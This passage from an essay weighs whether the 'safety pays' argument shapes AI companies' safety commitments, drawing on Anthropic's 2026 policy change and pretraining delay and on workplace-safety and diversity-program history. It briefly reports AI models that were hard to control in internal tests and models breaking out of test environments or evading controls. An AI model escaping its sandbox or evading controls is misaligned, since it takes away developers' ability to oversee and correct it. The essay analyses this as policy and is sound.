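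The new policy could help distinguish these explanations. In the February version, Anthropic promises to delay development or release as needed if it has a clear lead with an extremely capable model, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't. Competition is a weaker excuse in those cases, so a refusal to delay would suggest that competition was never the main reason. But Anthropic decides for itself whether either case applies, and the capability threshold is very high.

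Even the old policy covered only catastrophic risks. A company could have followed it fully while its models put people out of work or treated them unfairly. Anthropic addresses some other harms through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society, but it had never promised to pause over them.

### Models held back

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that no specific incident had caused the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,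 reports that he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to safety work. This is better evidence than a count of papers, because the company took people away from work that earns money. If the safety teams didn't shrink in other ways, the move increased both the amount of effort on safety and its share of the total.

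A week earlier, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) had described an argument inside both companies, based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who knew the possible consequences of release feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

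A company that holds a model back loses sales, but it can offset some of the loss by using the model for its own research or to make products that it does sell. Internal use also leaves some of the danger in place. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Restraint can also be good for business. A company that released a model it couldn't control might face lawsuits and lose customers, so loss of control is an adoption risk as well as a danger to everyone else. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. Investors may have thought that the delay reduced the risk of a disaster, or that a company with models too powerful to release must be ahead of its competitors. One day's share price isn't enough to tell which, or whether investors would have welcomed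 a year's delay as much.

Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice to pause for an extended period. A six-week delay during which the share price rose doesn't seem to meet that standard. But the delay counts against the simpler view that a company under commercial pressure will never slow down, especially since it came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a sale that raised $81 billion.

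### Competition or the pitch?

The events of 2026 offer little evidence that Anthropic dropped its promise because it had been telling people safety is good for business. It was already making that argument in 2025, while the promise was in force. When it withdrew the promise, it blamed competitors and governments and didn't argue that safety has to pay for itself. Its new policy also acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". People who had come to see safety only as an investment would be less likely to write that.

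Stated reasons are weak evidence of motives, since no company would announce that it had stopped caring about outsiders. But competition would have put pressure on the promise regardless of what anyone at Anthropic said about safety and sales. Similar remarks by the head of Google DeepMind suggest that a rival that had never promoted safety as good for business would face the same pressure. This looks mostly like an effect of incentives rather than of the sales pitch.

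The pitch could still have contributed indirectly. If "safety leads to sales" helped Anthropic win customers and investors, it also changed the company's incentives, because more people expect growth and would object to a long pause. But Anthropic's products might have attracted the same customers and investors without the pitch.

A law that applied to every developer would better test whether competition is the main obstacle. In his November essay, Amodei called for rules that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improved to match. He still thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. If competition is the main obstacle, developers should be willing to accept expensive delays once their rivals have to accept them too. Competition would be a less convincing explanation if they still resisted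 measures that protected outsiders and brought in no revenue.

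## The same pitch in workplace safety and diversity

Since at least the early 1990s, government agencies have told employers that safety is good for business, and management writers have made a similar case for a diverse workforce. Both pitches are old enough for researchers to have studied which problems they helped with and which they left out.

### How regulators came to argue that safety pays

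In 1993 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published a study of what accidents cost employers. It later ran a campaign called Good Health is Good Business and offered companies a calculator to work out their own losses. Personnel Today quoted the HSE's chairman, Bill Callaghan, as saying that poor health and safety was "a competitiveness issue" and that many employers didn't realize how much their firms were losing. Brightmine's *Safety is "enlightened self-interest"* describes another part of the campaign, 19 case studies of organizations that had gained financially from investing in safety.

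The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also tells American employers that safety is good for business. Its web page *Business Case for Safety and Health* lists lower compensation and medical costs, fewer penalties and better productivity among the benefits. OSHA's $afety Pays calculator estimates how much a company would have to sell to cover the cost of an injury. Suppose an injury costs $40,000 directly and another $40,000 in disruption. A company with a 4% profit margin would need $2 million in additional sales to make up the loss. This makes the cost vivid, but a manager deciding whether to buy a machine guard also needs to know how likely the injury is and how much the guard would reduce that chance.

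*The Business Case for Safe, Healthy & Productive Work* (O'Neill, 2014), a report partly funded by the national agency Safe Work Australia, is more skeptical. It argues that companies shouldn't use financial cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to control a risk to workers, because the figures leave out too much. O'Neill thinks the legal case for controlling risks is clearer. Australian employers must eliminate or minimize such risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and cost can override this duty only when it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Financial analysis is still useful for choosing the cheapest of several equally effective measures.

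### What the counts captured

*The Costs of Poor Safety in the Workplace* (Jacobson and Mottiar, 1997) used a version of HSE's accident form in Ireland. For 12 weeks, managers filled it in for every accident that cost more than £5 or took up more than 15 minutes. They recorded direct costs, such as taxis to the hospital and spoiled materials, and the time that the injured person, colleagues and managers lost. In the Republic of Ireland, five of the 14 firms reported 104 accidents, which cost an average of £226 each. In Northern Ireland, seven of the 11 firms reported 47 accidents, which cost an average of £103 each.

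Safety advocates often compare these costs to an iceberg because most of them are hidden. Based on the totals for the Republic, lost time cost about £9.50 for every £1 of direct cost. But more than 80% of that lost time was the injured workers' own time. A firm pays their wages whether or not they have an accident, so it loses that money only if their work goes undone or it pays someone extra to do it.

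Cutler and James's *Does Safety Pay?* (1996) criticized HSE's original study. The study's method measures what accidents cost but not what it would cost to prevent them, so it leaves open whether safety pays. The five firms in the Republic lost an average of about £4,700 each over the 12 weeks, or roughly £20,000 a year. At that rate, a firm that spent £30,000 a year to prevent all its accidents would have spent more than it saved.

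The method also missed most illness. In the HSE-funded study *Perceptions of the cost implications of health and safety failures*, Haefeli, Haslam and Haslam (2005) asked British organizations to keep similar records for 4 to 16 weeks. Forty of them recorded 795 accidents, costing £195 on average, but only three cases of work-related illness. Yet illness accounts for 72% of the national total cost in HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025).

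Companies notice when somebody cuts a hand, but often can't tell whether an employee's bad back or depression came from work. Of the 129 organizations that Haefeli and colleagues studied, about a quarter had tried to measure what accidents cost them, and none had systematically done so for illness. Even HSE's national cost figures leave out diseases such as cancer that appear long after the exposure that caused them, because the figures cover only harm from current working conditions. HSE has estimated the cost of work-related cancer separately.

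A 12-week count is no better at capturing rare disasters. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cost £100 million. Its expected loss is £100,000 a year, far more than the Irish firms lost to minor accidents. But a manager recording accidents for 12 weeks would have less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing the explosion.

Anyone who makes a business case for AI safety from a company's own records is likely to have the same problem. The records will show how often a chatbot gave a wrong answer and how long staff spent correcting it, but not whether junior employees are failing to learn their jobs. They also probably won't include any harm that hasn't happened yet.

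### Who bears the cost, and what moved employers

HSE puts the annual cost of injuries and new illness at £22.9 billion. Individuals bear £13.4 billion of this, mostly in pain and lost quality of life, the government bears £5.2 billion, and employers bear £4.3 billion. Employers therefore bear about 19% of the cost on average. But £1.6 billion of their share is insurance premiums, which may hardly change when one firm prevents one accident. Excluding premiums, employers bear about 12%. O'Neill reports that Australian employers bear about 5% of the economic cost of work-related injury and illness, or 16% if premiums are included.

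These shares are low for a field with compulsory insurance, inspectors and courts that have handled workers' injuries for more than a century. A worker who loses a finger on the job knows about the injury and which employer is responsible. Applicants rejected by biased software seldom know that bias was the reason or who is responsible for it, so companies probably pay for an even smaller share of that harm, unless discrimination law makes up the difference.

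The campaigns had modest effects on employers. Haefeli and colleagues credit them with some improvements in how companies managed health risks. But they also cite an earlier survey of 1,800 employers in which only 10% said evidence of the effect on their business would prompt them to do more about work-related illness. Most pointed to regulation, awareness of hazards and moral duty. In the researchers' own interviews, few people thought the cost of accidents was their organization's main reason for managing safety. Interviewees put more weight on liability claims, insurance, reputation, morale and moral obligation.

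Several of those reasons are financial too, so the interviews suggest that adding up the cost of past accidents was a weak way to appeal to employers' financial interests, not that employers ignored money. Most organizations that kept records for the study found roughly the costs they had expected, and most didn't start measuring costs regularly or change how they measured them.

OSHA's page includes evidence that enforcement does more. In California, workplaces that the state inspected at random had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower compensation costs over the next four years than similar uninspected workplaces. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales. In one sense this is the best evidence for the pitch, since safer workplaces seem to have saved money without losing business. But the employers could have made those savings earlier, and they didn't until the state inspected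 them.

A study of Pennsylvania factories found that injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but not after inspections without one. Factories that got penalties may have had more problems that were easy to fix, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. In Washington state, visits from consultants who couldn't impose fines may also have reduced injury claims. Practical advice about their own workplace may therefore persuade employers who aren't persuaded by a general claim that safety pays.

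### Safety has to pay for the person deciding

Some safety measures would save a company money without benefiting the manager who has to approve them. In his 1999 article *For whom does safety pay?*, Hopkins accepts that safety may be profitable in an abstract sense but calls this irrelevant unless the relevant decision makers benefit. He argues that they too often don't benefit from preventing major accidents.

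Suppose a plant can save $10 million a year by putting off maintenance, but doing so adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a $2 billion disaster. The extra risk costs the company an expected $20 million a year, so putting off the maintenance is a bad decision. But a manager who runs the plant for two years has about a 98% chance of leaving before the extra risk causes a disaster, and can cite $20 million in savings when applying for the next job. In the funding model, that manager bears a smaller share of the harm than the company does and discounts the future more heavily.

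Hopkins illustrates his argument with three well-known disasters and a mine disaster in Australia. In the first, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987, killing 193 people. In *Corporate responsibility in an age of deregulation*, Spooner, whose son was among the dead, describes the ferry rolling over on a clear, still evening. It had sailed with its bow doors open. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had refused. The light would have cost little, but those managers would have seen no benefit from it in a year when no ferry sank.

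In 1984, a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed close to 2,000 people within a short time. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the plant was unprofitable, its owner was running it down, and important safety equipment was missing or didn't work. For local managers, repairs would have added to the losses of a business with little future, and most of the people the repairs would have protected lived outside the plant.

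The Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Managers on two connected platforms kept pumping oil after the fire started, partly because they didn't think they had the authority to stop production. Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, traces the disaster partly to distorted communication and claims that rig owners might find it rational to adopt radical reforms. Hopkins's argument suggests that the owners' interest might not be enough, because reforms that are rational for an owner can still hurt a platform manager's production record.

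Eleven men died in an explosion at the Moura coal mine in Queensland in 1994. Hopkins attributes the explosion to organizational failure in a book that includes a chapter on the "safety pays" argument. As in the other cases, the danger built up inside an organization with many decision makers.

All four cases ended in disaster, so we can't infer from them how often managers in the same position did spend the money. But they make it plausible that a business case aimed at the company will fail to persuade the people who run it. A product manager at an AI company may hear that safety protects the brand, while their promotion still depends on this quarter's user numbers.

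### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP then appointed an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to review safety at its American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, equipment failures and other problems that can cause a fire or explosion and kill many people at once. A refinery's process safety can get worse even while its personal safety improves.

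*Risky Rewards*, by Hopkins and Maslen, reports that BP paid bonuses at every level of the company, mostly for productivity and low costs. The safety component depended largely on injury rates. The refinery had many dangerous gas releases each year, and BP could have counted them to measure how well it was managing the risk of explosion, but it left them out of the bonuses. Many managers didn't know that preventing explosions was different from preventing everyday injuries, or assumed that attention to injuries would also prevent explosions.

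The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, put more emphasis on cost-cutting. Its 2007 report found that BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999, soon after it bought the previous owner of the Texas City refinery. BP sought another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in disrepair. The refinery had also cut its training budget and passed up chances to replace the vent stack with a safer flare system. The Baker panel, however, said it didn't have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs.

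Cost pressure and poor measurement explain the disaster better than the "safety pays" argument does. Cost targets gave managers a reason to cut maintenance and training. Because BP judged safety by injury rates, the cuts didn't seem to make the refinery more dangerous. Nothing in these accounts suggests that managers neglected explosions because someone had told them safety was profitable. A business case for process safety might have helped, since the explosion cost BP billions of dollars. But a business case based on counts of ordinary accidents, as in HSE's method, would have encouraged managers to focus on those accidents, as the bonuses already did.

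Airlines show that a commercial reason can support work on preventing rare disasters. Hopkins and Maslen note that no airline would take a low rate of staff injuries as proof that its planes are safe. A crash kills customers and can put an airline out of business, so its leaders take the risk seriously. This fits the prediction that companies will work hardest on risks that come back to them. BP complicates that prediction, because it should have had a very good business case for preventing its second disaster, the 2010 oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Hopkins (2022), in *Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety*, puts the cost at more than $60 billion, about half of what BP had been worth.

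BP later changed what it rewarded. In 2012, safety determined 30% of its top executives' annual bonus, and the safety measures included leaks and spills as well as injuries. Even with better measures, people whose pay depends on them may report fewer incidents instead of having fewer. Hopkins and Maslen say that bonuses for low injury rates have had this effect.

The distinction between personal and process safety carries over to AI fairly well. A developer could reduce its chatbot's error rate every month and learn nothing about whether a more capable model might evade its controls, just as a refinery could reduce sprained ankles without learning whether it might explode. Incidents in which a model breaks out of a test environment are more like the gas releases at Texas City, since they may warn of something much worse. But engineers understand what makes a refinery explode and know roughly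 how a small leak becomes a large fire. AI developers have much less experience to draw on in judging which small failures predict large ones.

### Believing that there is no conflict

In May 2020, an explosion at Anglo American's Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland seriously injured five men. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Grosvenor Fire Case Study* (2023) quotes Hopkins's analysis that senior managers there had believed safety and productivity "went hand in hand" and that safety was never sacrificed to production. The official inquiry found that the mine had consistently produced coal faster than its drainage system could handle the methane released, and had repeatedly exposed workers to unacceptable risk.

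Critics of the business-enabler pitch worry about a similar harm. A manager who believes that safety and production always go together has no reason to look for cases where they conflict. EY's claim that speed and safety in AI reinforce each other could also discourage managers from looking for such conflicts.

But Hopkins puts most of the blame on how the company was organized. The mine's managers answered for production in monthly performance reviews, while head office in London audited how the mine managed catastrophic risks only once every three years. Before the explosion, the head of technical services in Brisbane recommended drilling three horizontal holes to drain gas. The mine's general manager agreed, but a later risk assessment at the mine reduced the number to two. Under time pressure, workers abandoned one partway and never started the other. The mine also had five ventilation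 officers in 19 months. Hopkins's inquiries suggest they resigned when they realized they didn't have the resources or influence to do the job.

The managers' belief may have made these decisions easier to accept, but the same production targets would probably have led them to make similar decisions without it. Hopkins therefore proposes that technical specialists sit on each mine's management team, but that their bonuses and promotions depend on senior specialists who answer to the chief executive. BP adopted a similar structure after 2010, and Boeing made a similar change after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

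BP credits its new structure for its lack of major accidents since, but 12 years at one company is weak evidence because major accidents are rare. Hopkins himself, in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (2013), notes that British and Norwegian offshore platforms had two disasters with large loss of life in the 1980s and none in the next 25 years, after both countries tightened their rules. He concludes that even this difference involves too few accidents to be conclusive.

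Most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked authority too. If Hopkins is right, giving responsible AI staff a separate reporting line to the chief executive would help more than a better commercial or moral argument.

### Why profitable safety still goes undone

Some evidence also supports the pitch. Jacobson and Mottiar cite reports that Mobil Chemical reduced its direct accident costs from $18 million in 1982 to $2 million in 1993 with a safety program that involved employees closely. A salt refinery in Ohio cut its workers' compensation costs from about $500,000 a year to $150,000 with a similar program. A boating company's costs and claims fell from 75% above the industry average to 15% below it after the company began paying cash to employees who went six months without an injury. Some of that drop may have come from workers not reporting injuries. None of these examples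 had a comparison group, and companies whose programs failed are less likely to appear in trade magazines. Still, some employers clearly had a financial reason to act, and some of their workers were probably safer as a result.

In *Selling Safety*, Sandman (2005) draws on his work as a risk communication consultant to explain why so many other companies passed up profitable safety improvements. He pictures the relationship between safety and profit as an upside-down U. A company that is too dangerous loses money to lawsuits, fines, staff turnover and a bad reputation, so it earns more as it becomes safer. Past some point, further safety costs more than it earns, and profits fall. Sandman thinks very few companies have passed the top of the curve, and says that some safety managers can list dozens of measures that would quickly pay for themselves.

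One of Sandman's clients sold safety consulting and offered to work only for a share of the savings. Many senior managers still weren't interested. Sandman suggests several reasons. Accepting that accidents are preventable means accepting some blame for earlier ones. Some managers think injured workers were just careless. Others feel that safety is beneath someone with a business degree, or resent the suggestion that an outsider could run their operation better. Sandman says he isn't sure of these explanations, and he offers no data. But if he is right, a better estimate of the return would do little to change these managers' minds.

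Unlike critics of the business case, who worry that companies will do only what pays, Sandman worries that companies will call safety a core value, put the words on the wall and do nothing. He argues that a manager who admits that accidents waste money owes it to shareholders to prevent them, but a manager can call safety a value without committing to anything specific. He thinks employees also find the business case easier to believe, because they know the company cares about profit. He recommends arguing from both profit and values.

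One of the safety experts who read his draft disagreed. This expert thought the savings were usually trivial, and pointed to Paul O'Neill, a former chief executive of the aluminum company Alcoa. O'Neill claimed to have told his accountants that he would fire anyone who tried to prove the business case for safety, because he wanted safety to be a human value. Alcoa became famous for taking safety seriously. A chief executive can make that approach work more easily than a safety manager with no budget.

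Sandman thinks a company is much better off injuring an employee than giving a neighbor cancer. He guesses that society can take the neighbor's cancer 100 or even 1,000 times more seriously. In his account, companies cleaned up pollution because regulators, lawyers and activists made them, while there is "no safety Greenpeace" for workplace injuries. So harming outsiders becomes expensive for a company when the victims have organized allies and people can trace the harm to its source. This may help explain why companies do more about copyright infringement by AI than about unfairness.

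### How the business case changed what diversity meant

The history of diversity programs bears on a different part of the worry, that a new reason for a program may change what the program is about. Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita studied this in *Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law* (2001) by analyzing what American management periodicals published about diversity from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s.

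US civil rights law had barred employers from discriminating on a fairly short list of characteristics, including race, sex, religion and national origin. The list reflected a history of excluding particular groups. Management writers argued instead that a varied workforce would help a company succeed. If variety helps, there is no reason to stop at the law's list. Management periodicals added differences in thought, lifestyle, culture, dress and much else, and often gave them the same weight as differences in race and sex.

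The longer list could leave the original groups with less attention. Suppose a company replaces a two-hour training session on race and sex discrimination with a three-hour session on diversity, which gives half an hour each to race, sex and four other differences. Total training time has risen by half, but the time for race and sex has fallen from two hours to one, even though nobody argued against civil rights or proposed cutting anything.

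A longer list can also help people the law doesn't protect. Federal law didn't clearly protect gay employees from job discrimination until 2020, so a company that included them in its program in the 1990s was doing more than it had to. Whether the business case helped or hurt outsiders overall depends on which differences companies acted on, and how.

This is more direct evidence about changing priorities than anything in the history of workplace safety, because the stated reason and the subject matter changed together, and the new subject matter follows naturally from the new reason. But Edelman and colleagues studied what people wrote for managers, not what companies spent or whom they hired. The Reagan administration had also weakened the enforcement of affirmative action in the 1980s, which gave personnel specialists a reason to look for arguments that didn't depend on the law. Without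 the business case, some of their programs might have disappeared, in which case the relevant comparison is between a diluted program and none.

RAI could change in the same way. The term already covers a wide range of concerns, and an executive who values RAI for speeding up adoption has good reason to add accuracy, cybersecurity and protection of the company's own data. The company could then report a larger RAI budget each year by counting security spending in it, while its bias testing team stayed the same size or shrank.

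The comparison is weaker in one respect because no law lists the groups that companies must protect across all uses of AI, though discrimination law does apply when companies use AI to hire or lend. Diversity programs began with a list of protected groups that Congress had written, so researchers could see what management writers added to it. Without a similar list for AI, it is harder to notice when a company stops counting a group among those it is supposed to protect.
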